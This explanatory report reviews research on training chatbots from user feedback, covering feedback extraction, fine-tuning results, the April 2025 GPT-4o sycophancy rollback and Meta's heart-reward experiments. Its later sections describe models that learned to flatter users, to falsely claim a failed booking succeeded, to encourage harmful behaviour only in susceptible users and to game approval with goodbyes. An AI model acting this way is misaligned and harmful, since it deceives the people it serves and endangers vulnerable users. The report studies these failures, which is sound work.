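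Paying people to be accurate also helps. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people rewarded for correct answers asked for AI advice less often, got more questions right and admitted ignorance somewhat more often. A company could pay a small group of users to check answers accurately, but paying every user would be expensive.

### Making it easier to say what is wrong

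Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and adds tools for giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions side by side, or open a panel where the model generated questions to clarify a vague complaint. Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT for writing tasks about their own experiences, such as a fellowship application.

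| Messages that gave feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clear wording could easily be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. Some of the extra length may come from highlighted text that the program attached to people's comments. Participants found it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but they rated their productivity and the finished text about the same for both programs. Nine of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

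The participants got all the tools at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. They were also writing about their own lives and knew when the model got a fact wrong. The tools may help people describe mistakes they have already found, but the experiment provides no evidence that they help people find mistakes. The researchers also didn't train a model on the comments to see whether it improved.

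Simpler changes may get more people to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. All the eBay users Frik and colleagues tested noticed the buttons when they were directly below the answer. Most liked choosing from a short list of common problems, with a text box for details, and found eight choices reasonable. Some thought a list made their feedback more likely to reach the right people. The study recorded what people did and said in hour-long interviews, so it doesn't show how many more people would give feedback in everyday use.

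The feedback options a product lists also affect which problems people report. Many of the products asked about accuracy and tone but left out bias or harm, or put them in a separate menu. If a list includes "inaccurate" but not "agreed with me when I was wrong", the company will probably get far fewer reports of flattery.

### Asking later

A delayed rating gives people time to find out whether an answer was right. In the shopping experiment described earlier, ratings of a misleading chatbot fell sharply once people knew what they had bought. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* likewise adjusted their trust only when they learned the correct answers.

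A company could use the same idea in a real product by asking a traveller the next day whether the train left from the platform the chatbot named. But someone who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may still think a week later that the advice was good, even if it was bad.

Perhaps few people would answer such a message, and those who did might be the ones with the strongest feelings. The company would then have the same problem as with its buttons. It could reduce this problem by choosing users at random, paying them a little to reply, and asking a specific question such as "Which platform did the train leave from?" instead of "Was this answer helpful?"

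## Are the corrections people type into chats useful for training?

The corrections people type into chats often contain enough information to fix the answer being corrected, but it is less clear whether training on them improves a model's later answers. Developers have to pick the corrections out from ordinary messages, and about half apply only to the person who wrote them. Praise is rare, and some of it rewards answers the model shouldn't have given. Several teams have trained models on user conversations and reported improvements, though other parts of the training may explain much of the gain.

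### Finding feedback in chat logs

Most of this research builds on Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, who sorted feedback into five kinds. Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a treaty, and the chatbot gives the year they ratified it. She might reply in any of these ways (the last if she misses the mistake):

| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases found |
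|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "What year did they sign it?" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that when they signed it?" | 24 |
| Pointing out the error and giving the fix | "No, they signed it in 1848." | 18 |
| Pointing out the error without the fix | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

The counts come from 223 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chats with 25 models. One of the researchers read all 223 and found feedback in 77, about a third.

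Corrections are useful for training in different ways, depending on what the user types. A message that includes the fix shows what the answer should have been, while "That's wrong" only marks an answer to avoid. If the user rephrases the request and the model's next answer is better than its first, the two answers can be used as a preference comparison.

The researchers then had Mixtral, an open model, search for feedback automatically. In the conversations they had read, it marked 134 passages, and only 58 of these matched the 101 human-labelled cases. Some of the mismatches were debatable. After a chatbot described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researcher labelled it a new question. In the full dataset, Mixtral found about 174,000 examples, roughly 15 negative ones for each instance of praise.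 If the same share of these were correct, about 75,000 were real feedback by the researcher's standard.

Training on about 8,400 praised answers made three small base models much better at chatting. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the base models' 69% to 82% of the time. But almost any chat data would help a base model. GPT-4 preferred the largest model's answers to its base version's 75% of the time after training on randomly chosen chats, and 78% of the time after training on praised answers. Also using answers that drew complaints as examples to avoid raised the 78% to 79%.

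### How common feedback is

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. WildChat is a set of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. The table leaves out one LMSYS conversation they dropped because of a labelling error.

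| User's message | Contained feedback, LMSYS | Contained feedback, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These figures overstate how common feedback is in ordinary use. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations at random, but these averaged five or six follow-up messages, while a typical WildChat conversation has about 2.5 turns.

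Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages on a much larger scale. By their count, about 45% of follow-up messages were feedback, including simple repeats of the same request. In 83% of messages after the fifth turn, users tried the same request again and gave feedback. So feedback does dominate long conversations, probably because people who got a good answer had less reason to continue.

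### Why praise is a poor guide

Only 1.25% of the user messages that Jin and colleagues classified were praise. *WildReward* found a share of 1% in a separate sample of 10,000 WildChat follow-ups. Users have less reason to send praise than a correction, because a correction can get them a better answer.

Some of the praise rewards bad behaviour. In both datasets, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that led to praise with 1,000 random ones, and an automatic tool rated the prompts that led to praise as slightly more toxic. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. Many of the LMSYS prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. The researchers don't say how many such cases there were, but a developer who treated all praise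 as a sign of a good answer would be training the model to break its own rules.

People also thank a model for trying. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small models that worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts those users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The program that read their reactions understood them correctly, but 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures the customers had thanked the model for.

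In a shopping test, the simulated users knew what the model had bought. One version of the program counted polite goodbyes as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed. For two weeks, a more careful version kept four of five models close to the results of training on true outcomes, but their performance then declined. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

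### How well a program can find feedback

Because of the problems with praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback. They wrote a more detailed prompt for finding it and tested GPT-4o-mini on the conversations in which they had labelled every message. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was not. Its overall accuracy was 42%, whereas labelling every item as feedback would have been 67% accurate, because about two thirds of the items in this test were feedback.

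Accuracy was 55% for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback, and 49% for the full set of categories. These scores should not be higher than the yes-or-no score if all three cover the same messages, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Two human labellers agreed with each other much better (κ = 0.70 for the yes-or-no question). GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

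### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old prompts, either from the prompt alone or by revising the original answer in light of the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on about 20,000 of these answers at a time.

They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results for models trained on WildChat data.

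| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. With LMSYS data, the WildBench pattern was the same, but only Vicuna gained on MT-Bench. Mistral scored slightly but significantly lower on MT-Bench with complaints than with random prompts.

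One possible explanation is that WildBench questions state in detail what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. If one user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on the revised answer may learn to leave out cheese even for users who didn't ask for a vegan recipe.

The design of the experiment may also have made the complaints look less useful than they are. GPT-4o-mini's input contained the older model's weak answer when it revised, but contained only the prompt when it wrote a new answer. The revisions may have kept faults from the old answers, so the experiment can't show whether the complaints or the old answers lowered the WildBench scores.

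### The case that the tests are at fault

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in September, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, that the feedback is useful but LLM judges fail to recognise the improvement. They took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats and had two models each revise the original answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without. Both revisions started from the same answer, which avoids the problem in the earlier experiment. An LLM judge that could see the comment checked whether each revision addressed it.

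A judge without access to the comment then compared the two revisions. The last row of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problems fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the problem | 34% of 215 cases | 54% of 274 cases |

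The researchers' explanation is that models more often polish the style when they revise without feedback, and the judge rewards this. In a related test, they planted single errors in good answers, and the judge preferred the original to the damaged version at least 96% of the time. The judge could spot an error when little else differed, but often missed one when the answers also differed in style.

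The judge also did worse on problems that similar models couldn't fix unaided. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of answers with planted errors. It chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error itself, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback.

Liu and colleagues' own data partly support this reply. When their reward model was given only the user's first message, it scored the revised answer higher than a new one 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. Hiding the complaint clearly biases the test against answers that address it, but even with the complaint included, the revised answers did only about as well as the new ones.

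### How strong is the reply?

The best evidence in the reply comes from the planted errors, because the researchers knew that the feedback on them was right. Feedback that included the fix raised the share of errors repaired from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. Even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong added 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Human labels agreed well with the automatic check in this part of the study (κ = 0.81).

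On real conversations, agreement was much lower (κ = 0.24, from 63 usable cases). That weakens both main results, because the researchers used the same check to measure the gains and to select the 215 cases on which the judge seemed to do badly. If half of those cases didn't belong there, because both revisions or neither had fixed the problem, and the judge chose the revision made with feedback in 20% of that half, then it chose correctly in 48% of the rest. That is still poor, but much better than 34%.

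The check also measures whether a revision does what the user asked, not whether the user was right. If a user wrongly insists that a treaty dates from 1846, a model that changes the date to 1846 counts as having addressed the feedback. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is only an approximation on real data.

Their claim that language models can't detect the improvement is also too strong. The judge that compared the two revisions didn't see the user's comment, and without it a person might also choose the more polished answer. In a smaller test with planted errors, where another model (GPT-OSS-20B) wrote the revisions, the judge picked the only correct revision 95% of the time.

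Much of the feedback is also specific to the person who gave it. Gemini 3 Flash judged that only 47.9% of it would improve the answer for other people asking the same question, and the study used only that part. A human reader agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. A developer would therefore have to discard about half the feedback, using a filter that makes some mistakes.

Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback. Revising an answer with a correction in view is much easier than answering a new question without one. If a user points out that a program should import the pandas library instead of numpy, the model can fix that line but may learn nothing that helps with the next program. The researchers expect their findings to hold in training, but that hasn't been tested.

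Biased judging also can't easily explain all of the earlier training results, because the same GPT-4 judge gave models trained on complaints higher scores on MT-Bench in three of four cases but lower scores on WildBench in all four.

### Models trained on user conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model on such feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite answers that users had been unhappy with, using the follow-up message as a guide. They filtered the rewrites for quality and used DPO to train the model to prefer them to the originals. For comparison, they trained another version on answers generated without the feedback or the original answer. The table shows win rates for the first two tests and a score for the third. Language models judged all three.

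| Training | Held-out WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came without any feedback. The users' comments added 5.7 points on conversations like those in the training data, but about one point or less on the two general tests. Filtering mattered more than the comments did. Training on the feedback raised the win rate on WildChat conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

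The experiment may understate the value of the comments. To avoid training on OpenAI's answers, the researchers replaced them with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so some complaints must have been about mistakes that were no longer there. Ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 73% of the time, but they didn't compare them with answers from the model trained without feedback, so this result doesn't show what the comments contributed.

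The researchers also reported that scores on reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on feedback about mathematical errors. That feedback came from simulated users who relied on existing human labels to point out the faulty step, and real users would be less reliable.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message without classifying it or writing a new answer. Their method measures how the message changes the model's view of each word (strictly, each token) in its earlier answer:

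score of a word = log(probability with the user's next message in view / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains. Suppose the word "water" had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.05 with the complaint in the model's context. Its score is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the word less likely in that position. An unrelated next message, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so the model learns little from it. The method therefore doesn't need an accurate feedback detector, but the model has to understand the complaint.

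The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations, first a set selected for feedback and then a random sample. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
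| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Programs check the answers on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, so a judge's preference for polished answers can't explain the gains there, which are about one point each. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training that model to imitate the answers in the conversations made it worse on four of the five measures, so imitation doesn't explain its gains.

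The experiment didn't include a model trained with each user's next message replaced by one from a different user. That comparison would show how much the real messages contributed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe answers.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tackle the problem of personal requests with a system that splits each message into parts. The system changes the model's default behaviour to reflect corrections that any good answer would need. It uses optional requests, such as one for an analogy from cooking, to train a separate component that decides when a similar change would suit a later answer. It doesn't learn from unrelated or unclear parts. The researchers report strong results on two benchmarks. However, the model itself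 sorts the messages, so it could still turn a user's mistaken correction into a default.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train models on the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, and experts in the relevant subjects would judge the results. Specialists would first select a few thousand corrections that are right and useful to other people. One model would then revise each original answer three times, once with its correction, once without it, and once with a correction from an unrelated chat. The researchers would apply the same quality filter to all three sets of revisions, keep the sets the same size, and train several copies of a model on each.

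The test questions should be new but likely to produce the same kinds of mistake, and the graders should check the facts without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 800 questions per model, a five-point difference would be two standard errors above zero if about half the answers are right. An LLM judge should grade the same answers twice, once with a note of the likely mistake and once without it.

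If the experts found that training on real corrections reduced errors but the LLM judge preferred the other models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right about both the feedback and the tests. If the experts found no difference either, the corrections would still be useful for fixing the answers they refer to, but there would be little reason to train on them in this way.

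## What happens when a company trains on its users' ratings?

Companies that train a model to earn its users' approval usually get more approval, but users give some of it for flattery, cheerfulness or well-timed goodbyes. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's main model in April 2025 after such training went wrong. In an experiment with Meta's chatbot, the side effects were milder but grew as training gave more weight to users' reactions. A second team at Meta gave such reactions only a minor role.

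### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI updated the model every few months. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones in a single model.

The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

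Changes that look harmless separately can together make flattery score higher than honesty. Suppose that honest criticism of a business plan scores 0.30 points more than flattery. The new feedback reward reduces that gap by 0.15, and two other changes reduce it by 0.10 each. Honest criticism still scores higher after any one of these changes, but after all three, flattery scores 0.05 more.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that staff called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

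Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it trusted the users' ratings over the testers' unease.

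The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Were the thumbs to blame?

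OpenAI's explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy differ in emphasis. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams also traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes in combination and called this an early assessment. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

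To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without them and compare the two. It hasn't published such a comparison, so the case shows that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy but not how much it did here.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, so the new reward can't explain all of the flattery. User feedback may still have contributed to GG's behaviour, since OpenAI says it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models to apply its written principles.

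User ratings could plausibly favour flattery more than paid ratings do. A commentary on the update, published in the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own café has a stake in hearing that it will succeed, while a paid rater usually doesn't.

### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative experiment at Meta, in which researchers changed only the weight given to user approval. They trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the hearts users can add to an answer by pressing and holding it.

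Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of answers, but Meta AI has enough users for that to be plenty of data. The researchers also chose hearts because their meaning is clear and because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

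This is weak evidence that earning more hearts keeps people coming back. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely to give hearts and to return. A ten-point increase is also very large when the average is 0.1%, and the largest gain in the experiment was about 0.03 points. Even if hearts directly caused people to stay, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

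The researchers trained a small reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. It learned to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart, based on the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. The researchers treated answers without a heart as negative examples, although most people who like an answer don't react to it.

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people usually dislike being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct the problem.

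The score predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier chatbot models, the correlation between a model's average score on 10,000 prompts and how often users gave it hearts was 0.95. However, none of those models had been optimised directly for hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it. The score also predicts only whether users will love an answer, not whether the answer is right.

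For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on paid raters' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
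|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts' share of the total weight | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but a few users may have given many of the hearts.

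The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not longer. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell at both weights.

The model also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart when they are about to leave, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. But goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. Two more goodbyes per 100 answers, each with twice the usual chance of a heart, would add only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

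Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at the lower weight and consider that version a healthy balance. But the same habits had begun to appear in a milder form. That version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the version without hearts and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

### Four ways that reactions mislead

Another team at Meta decided against using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more. Its main reward came from paid raters, who chose the more engaging of two answers.

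The team also trained models to predict how users would react, for example whether they would press thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes. It found four biases in these predictions:

| Bias | What happens | What training could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reactions | Users ignore a helpful question and press thumbs-up on the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Praise at the end of chats | Thumbs-up often arrive when people are thanking each other and saying goodnight | Flattery and farewells |
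| Different approval rates by task | Romantic role-play and image requests, for example, have different shares of positive ratings | Answers that resemble a well-rated type of task |
| Leftover mood | The score depends on how happy the user seemed in earlier turns | Little improvement in the latest answer |

For example, a user asks for a dinner recipe and the chatbot asks about allergies. The user answers without rating the question, then presses thumbs-up when the recipe arrives. A model trained on those ratings may learn to skip the question and send a long recipe, even to someone with a nut allergy.

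Training pushed the reward too far in the team's twelfth version, V12. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model rated V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, how regularly people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05%), and use per active user fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis than most versions.

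Nie and colleagues attribute this failure to over-optimising the reward model, so it isn't a clean test of training on user reactions. In response, they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement began to rise again.

Because of the four biases and the V12 failure, the team now uses predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers. For each user message, the team picks the most suitable of its models and has it write several answers. If the top answer scores high enough, the team uses it as a fine-tuning example. Only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation proved reliable enough to use in the ranking. The later reinforcement learning relies on the paid raters' preferences.

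Ranking candidates limits the influence of user reactions, because the reactions can only affect the choice among answers the models already write. But it isn't a complete safeguard. Han and colleagues also trained their model on the best of four answers, but repeated the process for around 10,000 steps, which gave small preferences time to build up.

A model can also pick up bad habits without a biased reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the training chats.

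### Simulated users and the most susceptible

Researchers had warned about training on user approval before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested an extreme case in which approval is the only goal. They used language models to play the users, partly because exposing real people to such training would be unethical.

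The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones, using a method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and then repeated the process. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.
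- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed them too.

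Realistically, not every user in the therapy setting would reward bad advice, so the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible and gave them a background suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else sound advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the background didn't mention gullibility.

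An invented example shows why training would favour this behaviour:

| How the model behaves | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 20% | 80% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

A company that tracked only overall approval would see a rise of 1.4 points and might think the model had become slightly more helpful. Paid ratings carry less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the rater, whereas a user's messages can reveal a lot about the person who will judge the answer.

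Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped lying about bookings and more often discouraged the user from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

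### How far to trust simulated users

These experiments show that training a model on users' approval can lead it to manipulate people, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what kind of behaviour to reward, and they call the setting about risky decisions unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users would rate harmful answers highly, which is much easier to believe.

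Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic. Simulated conversations may therefore differ more from real ones the longer they last. This matters less in Williams's experiment, where the chats had only one or two turns, but an overly agreeable simulated user could still give approval too readily.

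Later research has extended the idea beyond chatbots that serve one user at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences and report that the competition led to misaligned behaviour. This is further evidence that the problem isn't limited to therapy or travel bookings, but like the earlier studies, it relied on simulated people rather than real ones.

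### How much weight approval gets

Meta's heart experiment gives the clearest evidence that a reward's weight matters, because the three versions of the model were otherwise trained in the same way. Tripling the weight on hearts roughly tripled the gain in hearts, from 9.7% to 28%, but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. Adding a new reward also reduces the influence of the old ones. With hearts at the higher weight, the helpfulness reward's share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%, although its own weight stayed at 0.7. OpenAI describes a similar weakening of its main reward but hasn't published the weights.

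A weight that works for one company may be too high for another, because the effect depends on the scale of each reward, how long training lasts and which answers each reward applies to. Han and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety, so the helpfulness reward didn't directly penalise an unhelpful goodbye in a conversation from the hearts set.

The same gap may explain why adding safety data did so little in the therapy experiment. The model could behave well on the safety prompts and still mislead susceptible users elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for being likely to get a heart only when it also has a high helpfulness score. The model would then get no reward for an empty goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but could still get one for a friendly goodbye at the end.

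### Liking an answer now or later

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

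Return visits cover a longer period than a click, but they don't necessarily show that an answer was good. HH, the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, did better than the other candidates on daily return. Someone may come back because the chatbot solved a problem or because it keeps flattering them. The engagement tests for Meta's AI characters have the same limitation, and they lasted only seven days.

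Ratings given after the outcome, as in the shopping experiment described earlier, would be a better measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a developer who trains a model to promote users' wellbeing has to choose between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. Those later judgements are slow to collect and hard for a reward model to link to a particular answer. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts.

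Companies also have commercial reasons to care about immediate approval. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less sycophantic model, which some users found cold. OpenAI responded by making it friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

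Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over allegedly false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold your attention".

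### Checks that don't depend on approval

An A/B test based on clicks and return visits is a poor check on a model trained to get clicks, because flattery can increase both clicks and visits. OpenAI's expert testers provided a more independent check, but the company overruled them. At Meta, the low win rate on internal conversations was a warning that V12 had learned something too specific to the user data.

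OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good. It also built tests for sycophancy. On one with fixed prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the size of the reduction suggests that a company can greatly reduce sycophancy once it measures it.

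Standard tests can miss manipulation that affects only a few people. The most harmful models in Williams's experiments often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

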